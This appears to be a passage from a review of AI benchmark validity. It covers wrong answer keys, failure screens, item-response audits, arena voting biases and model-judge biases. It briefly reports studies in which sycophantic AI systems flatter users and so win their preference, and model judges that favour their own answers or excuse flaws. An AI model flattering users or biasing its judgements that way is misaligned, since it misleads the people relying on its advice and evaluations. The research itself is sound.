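Kearns fitted his statistical model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as sarcasm, dates and logic. With an ordinary psychological model, which includes neither size nor the adjustment, one dominant capability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With Kearns's model, three substantial capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the single general capability mostly reflected model size. But his results include a version with the adjustment and without size, and it split the variation almost identically, into 41%,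 37% and 14%. So the adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the general capability.

He then tested prediction by hiding each task in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the hidden task. His method had a smaller error than an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average squared error across all 19 was 1.16, against 1.47. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would have the smaller error on at least 12 tasks about 36% of the time. A single task accounts for most of the gap in average error, and without it the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

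Kearns describes the results as valid estimates of capabilities, as far as these tasks allow. The results are better evidence that such a model is feasible than that its estimates are valid. All the tasks are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, and nobody has checked whether the three capabilities predict anything outside it.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some people would say that a benchmark doesn't have to measure what its name says if its scores are useful. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts needs a test whose scores track the quality of the summaries, and it doesn't need to define "comprehension". On this view, the worst fault of famous benchmarks is that they predict poorly. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, a prominent test of intelligence, do not necessarily do better on LMArena, where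 people vote for the answers they prefer.

The law firm is right, provided that it keeps checking the summaries. But prediction is an easier standard than it sounds, because most tests predict most things. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) therefore separates criterion validity, whether scores track an outside result, from incremental validity, whether they add anything to a measure of general capability. Suppose a "legal reasoning" test has a correlation of 0.7 with the quality of summaries, and both have a correlation of 0.8 with a general score. The correlation that remains once the general score is known is

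(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17.

The legal test explains only about 3% of the variation in quality that the general score leaves unexplained, although it appeared to explain about half of all the variation (0.7²). The firm could have used the general score and saved the cost of the legal test.

A benchmark that has predicted a skill in the past can also stop predicting it without warning. Among ordinary models, scores on the chest X-ray benchmark may well track skill at reading X-rays, since better models tend to be better at both. A hospital that relied on this correlation would have ranked the text-only model first. The correlation gives no reason to run the test without images, and someone would think to do so only after deciding that the test is supposed to measure vision.

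Prediction does not avoid the problem of definition either, because someone must choose the result to predict. The hospital program accurately forecast patients' costs, but its users were wrong to treat cost as a measure of illness. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that tests of a benchmark's structure and tests of its predictions give conflicting results for economic benchmarks of leading models, so passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing the other.

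A benchmark needs a more careful definition of what it measures when its users won't see how the system performs in use. The law firm can read its summaries every week and drop a test that stops working. A company that cites BBQ accuracy as evidence that its chatbot treats people fairly may never learn how the chatbot treated most of them. It therefore needs to say what it means by bias and show that BBQ measures it.

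## Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they all get nearly everything right. Benchmark builders then look for harder questions, often using a failure screen, a rule that keeps only the questions that chosen models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong, so the screen keeps questions with wrong keys along with hard ones.

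### Why failures collect errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key. A model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, and its answers to the other 50 match the wrong key 5% of the time. On average it is marked wrong on 95 sound questions and 47.5 faulty ones. Faulty questions therefore make up a third of those it is marked wrong on, compared with one in 20 on the whole test. If someone published the questions it was marked wrong on as a harder benchmark, a model that never made a mistake would score 67%.

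Requiring more models to fail makes the problem worse. Say that each extra model solves half of the sound questions that are left, and matches the wrong keys 5% of the time as before:

| Models that must all fail | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 47.5 | 45.1 | 49% |
| 3 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 64% |
| 4 | 11.9 | 40.7 | 77% |

Better models have the same effect. If the first model were right on 98% of the sound questions, 71% of its failures would be faulty questions. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general relation:

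error share among survivors = (overall error share × share of wrong labels that survive) / share of all items that survive.

For the first model in the example, this is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1425, or one third. The relation follows from counting, so it holds for any screen. The open question is how much faster real screens remove sound items than faulty ones.

### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

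Guo measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels. Two groups of researchers have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. For ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around each noticeable object. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo counted an original label as wrong if the relabelling did not find that class in the image, then ran hundreds of failure screens with 103 classifiers. These are some of the results, using ReImageNet as the truth:

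| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard network fails | about 25% | 28% |
| All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The last figure is 69% if ReaL is taken as the truth. The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, so neither figure is exact, but the pattern is the same in both. Applying the relation above to the ReImageNet figures shows that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images remained after the strictest screen, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

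Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed on were what a benchmark builder wants, a correctly labelled picture of a single object. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong.

Each time the number of survivors halved, the error share rose by a factor of about 1.4. A curve based on the 66 classifiers predicted results for two other model families with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Those tests used the same photographs, so they are stronger evidence that the curve works for new models than for new images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection, the curve predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed would have wrong labels, but 67% did.

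### Where the pattern fails

ImageNet-A is a well-known hard benchmark of web photographs, and its builders used a failure screen. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own images, the curve predicted that 60% of the remaining images would have wrong labels, but only 24% did. The prediction was too high because this screen let the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which left fewer images without making wrong labels more common among them. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, the prediction was within four percentage points of the actual share.

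The published ImageNet-A seems to be no worse than ImageNet itself. A volunteer who did not see any model's answers found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images they could decide. They were unsure about another 60, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. If 10% is about right, the rate is probably that low because the builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the screen. AdVQA's builders, who collected image questions that had fooled models, also removed those that annotators judged invalid. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in an ordinary collection of image questions but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%.

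Checking labels by hand doesn't guarantee that they are correct. ImageNet-Hard reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels after a manual check, and estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. Half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images have no correct answer in the key, according to ReImageNet's labels.

Correcting the answer key had little effect on how models compared. Guo rescored the models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had given the same wrong answer as the key. About 3.5% of pairs of models changed order, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places,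 because the wrong labels had penalised all the models in much the same way.

A failure screen mainly distorts claims about how hard the task is and how much room for improvement is left. A benchmark builder can avoid much of this by checking the labels of the selected items before publishing. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled class according to both relabellings. Models not used in the screen scored 44% on these images and 22% on the unchecked set. The checked images were still hard, but much of the apparent difficulty had come from the labels.

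### An audit of physics questions

Physicists have found similar problems in tests of expert knowledge. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe an audit led by researchers at Yale, who had noticed that models scored poorly on physics benchmarks but seemed very capable to the physicists using them. They examined six benchmarks and sorted the apparent failures into three groups:

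- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question.
- A grader error is a right answer that the scoring program rejects. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number.
- A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the key. One question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing. Another had −√2 as the answer, although the quantity it asked for can't be negative.

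For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models they tested, had got wrong on every attempt, according to the scoring program. For the other two, they reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 marked wrong | 3 | 40 | 13 |
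| PRISM-Physics | 74 marked wrong | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 marked wrong | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 marked wrong | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 5 | unknown | 21 |

On the first three benchmarks, which draw on existing exercises and exams or on similar problems, the model was not at fault in 148 of 152 cases. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions whose builders accepted only those that leading models failed. At least 86 of its 202 text-only questions were faulty, as one would expect from this kind of screening. But screening is not the only cause of faulty questions, since 30 of the 50 in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, were also faulty.

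Ansari and colleagues then dropped or repaired the faulty questions, corrected the grading and tested the models again. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose on every benchmark, and on HLE-Physics it went from 47.3% to 78.7%. These before and after scores come from different sets of questions. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number that the model got right:

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Average number right |
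|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model received credit for dozens of answers that the old scoring programs had rejected. On HLE-Physics, it got slightly fewer questions right than before, but its score rose because 86 questions had been removed. The model had failed all 86 in a separate run, so removing them would have raised its score even if they had been sound. The rise is therefore only as convincing as the reviewers' judgement that those questions were faulty.

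That judgement is open to some doubt. The reviewers, who were doctoral students in physics, saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review before they decided, which may have anchored their decisions. Across the four benchmarks, 196 questions had two reviewers, who disagreed on 56 of them. In 34 they disagreed only about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, one reviewer blamed the model.

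Even so, the errors would have to be very common for the original score to be accurate. If a quarter of the 86 excluded questions were sound and the model could not answer them, its score on HLE-Physics would still be about 66%. Ansari and colleagues also note that the model often solved an excluded question correctly and lost the mark because the key was wrong. Its accuracy on well-posed questions was clearly much higher than 47%.

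The corrected scores may still be somewhat too high, because nobody checked the HLE-Physics answers that the grader had accepted. Checking only the rejected answers can restore marks that a model deserved, but it can't find marks given in error.

### Errors in the model's favour

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, looked for errors in both directions. They audited nine benchmarks that ask a model to apply written rules, such as a tax form or a company's refund policy, to a case. Where they could, they kept the models' answers and changed only the key or the scoring program, so the scores before and after the change cover the same questions.

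Some faults in answer keys and scoring programs had lowered the models' scores. One tax form requires filers to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the key left out the second step, so the key gave one taxpayer who owed $703 a refund of $387. Restoring the step changed 27 of the key's 300 answers and raised three models' scores by 15 to 25 questions. In another set of tax cases, the scoring program deleted decimal points, which turned an answer of $259,487.13 into almost $26 million. It had accepted 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. After Xiao and Cai fixed this fault and a smaller one in how it handled zeros, it accepted 87 to 91.

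Other faults had given models unearned marks. One office task required an agent to tell managers the cost of some equipment and whether the budget would cover it. The scoring program checked only the cost, so test replies that reversed the conclusion about the budget got full marks. A scheduling task allowed at most one hour between requests, but its scoring program accepted a two-hour gap.

On ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, the scoring program skipped any question for which it found no usable answer instead of marking it wrong. It skipped 53 of the 285 questions for Gemma 4 31B and 24 for GPT6 Luna. Counting these as wrong lowered Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2% and put it slightly behind GPT6 Luna, which it had led.

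Errors in a key can also mislead the models being tested. One benchmark on bankruptcy law gives models certain amounts as already solved steps, but some of these amounts are too low. On 69 adapted cases, Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts, and all 69 when given no amounts. Rerunning the benchmark's own program would not reveal the error, because the program produces the same wrong amounts.

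These examples prove that the faults exist but not how common they are, because Xiao and Cai chose which benchmarks and cases to examine. They also tested only three models, with one answer per question, so the changes in the models' ranking may not be stable.

### Finding suspect questions from the pattern of answers

Having experts recheck every benchmark question is too expensive. A cheaper approach is to look for questions on which strong models do worse than weak ones. This often happens when the answer key is wrong, because weak models sometimes match it by luck.

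A simple check for faulty questions is to calculate, for each question, the correlation between getting it right and the overall score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) proved that this correlation must be positive if a test measures a single ability. They used it, along with two measures of how questions correlate with one another, to select questions for experts to review in nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the selected questions had a real fault.

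Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, describes each question in more detail. In the version that Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use, the chance that a model of ability *s* matches the key is

*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely strong one does. The ceiling should be close to 1 for a sound question. If the key is wrong, it may be close to 0. For a question with two options, with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, the two cases look like this:

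| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key if *d* = 1 | Chance of matching the key if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (−1) | 56% | 44% |
| Average (0) | 75% | 25% |
| Strong (1) | 94% | 6% |

Land and Bikel estimated the abilities of 114 models, then fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks because the second fit explained the answers better. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Leaving out those with debatable keys, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key.

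Those percentages are less certain than they look, because another model, GPT-5.4, judged each key by weighing the responses of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, the method will flag the question and GPT-5.4 may well judge a correct key to be wrong. The extra mathematics adds only a little, since simply ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% instead of 95%.

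Land and Bikel read the flagged questions and found three main causes of the suspect keys. Some benchmark builders had used mechanical rules, such as marking an answer as better because it passed a formatting check. Others had copied errors from older benchmarks, and some questions had no single best answer. One model may have learned the suspect keys from its training data, since it agreed with them 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time.

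A flagged question should be reviewed before its key is changed, because strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer while weak ones guess. A question can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest, and deleting such questions would make the benchmark narrower. These methods cannot check questions that pass the strictest failure screens, which every model fails, because a correlation cannot be calculated when all the scores are the same. Land and Bikel had to leave out questions that all the models answered in the same way.

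Wrong answer keys distort rankings most when models score close to the maximum. In GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, reviewers found faults in 88 of 997 questions. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the correction and second after it. Strong models rarely miss a sound question in GSM8K, so much of the ranking depended on the faulty ones. On ImageNet-Hard, where even the best model got about a third of the images wrong, real differences between models outweighed the wrong labels.

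### Automated audits

A model can also inspect the questions directly. This is particularly useful for tests of agents, in which a model does a task on a computer and a program checks the result. The instructions, the software environment or the check can be faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13% for mathematics, 14% for coding and about 42% for both medicine and safety. In one typical case, an agent had to set up an emulator so that other programs could send it keystrokes. The check worked only if the agent had put the connection at a particular file path, which was missing from the instructions.

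When people reviewed 56 of the major faults, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. The true rate of major faults is therefore probably below 25.7%, though the auditor also misses some. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently.

The results also suggest that it is better to screen questions by whether experts answer them correctly. The auditor found major faults in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, another set of very hard science questions. GPQA Diamond's builders kept only questions that two independent experts had both answered correctly. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that questions experts get right have fewer wrong keys than questions models get wrong.

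Removing every task with a major or minor fault raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. As with the physics questions, removing any tasks that models tend to fail would raise the scores, so the increase doesn't confirm that the removed tasks were faulty. On SWE-bench Verified the top three systems kept their places, while one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. Only two percentage points, or ten tasks, had separated 5th place from 15th, so a small change in score could move a system several places.

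### Screening against one model and then ranking it

Selecting questions because a model failed them can make a ranking unfair even if every answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 sound questions correctly, and 100 of the questions they fail are the same. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If B is newer, this will look like rapid progress, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

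Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a milder version of this with 18 language models and four benchmarks. Instead of screening questions by a model's final answers, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and discarded the test questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly. They then trained the models separately and compared them on the remaining questions. Stronger screening models generally produced harder tests for all the models, but scores fell furthest for models built on the same base as the screening model.

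The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the screening. This was partly noise. On MultiNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after a screen with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. When scores are that close together, a few lucky answers can change the ranking. The screens also kept more of the questions on which annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended most on the least certain labels.

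Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in two benchmarks whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model, but the evidence is weaker because there are so few examples.

The physics audit may have had the opposite bias. For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers removed faulty questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them, so faulty questions stayed in if only other models had lost marks on them. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3 percentage points after the audit. With 116 questions, that change could easily be chance, and GPT-5.6-Sol also came first on the two benchmarks where the choice of questions did not depend on its answers.

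The simplest remedy is to leave the screening model, and others built on the same base, out of the ranking. A benchmark builder who wants to include them can screen with a varied group of models, which spreads the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. The builder can also rank all the models on a random sample of the original questions and use the screened questions only to study the models' errors.

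## People and models as judges of open-ended answers

Many tasks given to language models have no answer key. If someone asks for a letter to a landlord, thousands of different letters would do, so a program can't score them against a stored answer. Evaluators therefore ask a judge, either a person or another language model (a "model judge"), to pick the better of two answers or give each one a mark.

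People seem to judge open-ended answers better when they choose between two than when they mark each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, and asked practising lawyers to judge them in both ways. When the lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one meant to be better 67% of the time. When they marked documents against a detailed list of criteria, their marks gave the intended order only 54% of the time, and marking took more than twice as long. Other criteria might have given better results. A drawback of comparison is that it doesn't record why the judge preferred one document.

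### From votes to a ranking

On websites known as arenas, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Most arenas turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

Arenas usually publish the strengths rescaled to 1000 + 400β / ln 10, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

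Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference in strength is ln 1.5, about 0.41. This makes A's rating 70 points higher than B's. If B beats C by the same margin, A is 141 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if no visitor compared them.

Nothing in this calculation refers to quality. If two models give equally good answers, but voters like bold text and one model uses more of it, that model gets the higher rating. (Companies can also raise a rating by testing many versions privately and publishing the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates.)

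### What voters reward

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured such tastes in 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They added a term to the formula for each difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …))).

Here Δ is the difference in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

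When they included only formatting features, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. That equals about 30 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46. The figure fell to 11% after they also controlled for length and language. Longer answers had 8% higher odds of winning, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. The order of the answers made no difference, since the first model won 49.9% of the votes.

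People who rate answers may not know which features they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*) reanalysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities were, partly because qualities such as factuality are hard to measure from wording. Still, people who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people thought were strong on it.

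A confident tone also makes an answer seem more correct. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of a model's mistaken messages when the wording was plain and 34% when it was hedged. The hedges helped there because the researchers had added them only to mistakes. When the model's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged, some correct ones were hedged too, and people thought those less likely to be right. A model that always sounds sure may therefore win more votes than one that expresses uncertainty.

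People also tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers that took their side 9% higher in quality than answers that did not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version of an AI system, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best.

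Even experts' preference votes don't measure safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 votes from clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. For the model with the highest preference score, 18% of the harmlessness ratings indicated a clinically meaningful failure, compared with 7% for the model that came second from last. This comparison is rough because the models had not all answered the same questions.

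Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' votes than ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did. But these features included clarity and completeness as well as length, and doctors have good reason to want clear, complete answers. The result shows that votes are not a measure of safety, but it is weaker evidence that superficial features misled the clinicians.

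### Adjusting for style

Once an arena has estimated the style terms, it can leave them out and rank the models by β alone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this adjustment to a large arena in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. Length was the strongest style factor. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also covers emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

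Adjusting for all the style features in Zilinskas and colleagues' data moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. One fell 48 places and another rose 43. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, switching on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

GPT-5.3's rise does not prove that the adjustment works, because it only confirms what most people already believed about GPT-5.3. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for independent evidence by comparing the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. The correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. On all seven benchmarks they could use, adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly, though each difference could be due to chance. The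 results show no sign that the adjusted rankings track capability better. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so this test did not cover them.

Adjusting votes for style may remove real quality along with bias. A better model may write longer answers because it covers more of the question, and use headings because its answers have a structure. The votes alone can't show whether voters prefer the style itself or the better content that comes with it. To find out, an evaluator would have to keep the content the same, vary only the style, and see how the votes change.

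Style is a legitimate part of an answer's quality when it helps readers do what they want to do. Numbered steps help someone assemble a bicycle, but bold text does not improve a translation. A confident tone helps only if the model is more often right when it sounds sure. The best style also depends on the medium. In one case from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people compared two answers to a request for an interesting fact about fish, one with three facts and one with a single fact. Those who read the answers preferred three facts, while those who listened to them preferred one.

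An arena meant to measure which answers people like should keep the raw ranking. Adjusting a preference ranking for the effect of bold text doesn't make it a measure of reasoning, so someone who wants to know which model reasons best needs a test of reasoning. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings, which at least shows how much the results depend on style.

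### The order of the answers

People's votes are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often use model judges instead. Unlike the visitors to Compar:IA, many of these judges have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Evaluators test for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could choose the sounder of two plans for a machine-learning experiment, using 1,858 pairs. One plan in each pair came from a published paper. The other was a copy to which a language model had added a flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text.

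Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its individual judgements, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its verdict therefore depended on the order in about 46% of pairs, twice the difference between those figures. When judges were right in only one order, it was often the order that put the sound plan first. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, but its verdict still changed with the order in somewhat under a fifth of pairs.

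Judges often noticed the flaw and then excused it. Some reasoned that the flawed method was standard practice in the field. Others treated extra detail as a sign of rigour, and one judge preferred a plan that leaked information to the model under test because the plan disclosed the leak. Telling the judges that one plan contained a flaw made them more accurate, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it.

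Marking each plan separately removes the effect of order, but it is harder than comparing two plans. Every model did between 4 and 19 percentage points worse when marking, and the lawyers also found it harder. Opus 5's marks favoured the sound plan only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The benchmark somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for a group of models. They also estimate, from checks by people with graduate training in the field, that only 86% of the pairs are valid. A judge that got every valid pair right and guessed on the rest would score about 90%, so Opus 5's score of 77.9% is closer to the best possible score than it appears.

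An evaluator can remove much of the effect of answer order by running every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counting a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgements, and it doesn't help with a judge that fails to penalise the same flaw in both orders.

### Length and self-preference

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. It is hard to measure on ordinary answers because longer ones are often more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by padding some answers with filler and cutting others to about 40% of their length. A judge that favours length will choose both the padded answers and the uncut ones, while one that assesses content will choose only the uncut ones. Claude chose the uncut answer in 96% of cases and leaned slightly against padding. All five judges tested could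 recognise a more complete answer.

In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model judge tended to choose the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equal. This bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems under test, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no system consistently gave longer answers than the rest. If one had, the bias would have raised its rank.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. A strong model's answers may really be better, so high marks for its own answers are not enough to show self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges gave their own answers significantly higher average marks than other models' answers, and two gave their own significantly lower marks. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers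 controlled for other differences.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses only questions the judge answered wrongly. The test measures how much more often the judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Without that comparison, a judge's ordinary confusion about a hard question could look like self-preference.

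*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answers to medical questions. If a judge ranks its own answer second on average and outside judges rank it third, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and seven still did so when the researchers removed the marking criteria.

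Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. This suggests that "self-preference" may come from errors shared by the judge and the answer, rather than from a preference for the model's own work. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will make that error in its answer, then mark the answer correct when it acts as judge. Judges also favoured the other answer from their own model family about as much as their own, which fits this explanation. Evaluators should therefore avoid using any of the compared models, or others from the same families, as judges.

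### An earlier mark in view

Companies often use a model judge to decide whether an answer is good enough. An answer that gets too low a mark goes back for revision, and the judge then marks the new version, sometimes with the old mark still in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the old mark affects the new one. They had eight models mark 20 texts of moderate to good quality, covering summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4.

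Each judge marked each text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. In the second, it also said that the answer was a revision. In the third, it gave the number of the attempt and an earlier mark as well. The researchers had drawn that mark at random from below the pass mark, and the text was the same in every condition. They made 192,000 calls to the judges in all. The table compares the third condition with the first:

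| Judge | Change in average mark | Change in share of answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The fall in marks is statistically significant for every judge except the last, although for Llama 3.3 70B it is too small to matter. The large number of calls makes the averages precise for these 20 texts but gives little evidence of how the judges would mark other texts.

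On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the fact that the answer had failed before, so the effect may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where a higher number produces a higher estimate. Its average mark was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier mark. An earlier mark of 3.9 lowered the result by about as much as one of 1.0. On a summary, however, its marks rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier mark.

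A company that asks for a second mark doesn't get the independent opinion it wants if the first mark influences the second. This is true even though the prompt did not say that the number was random, and a person who trusted the first marker would also be right to give that mark some weight.

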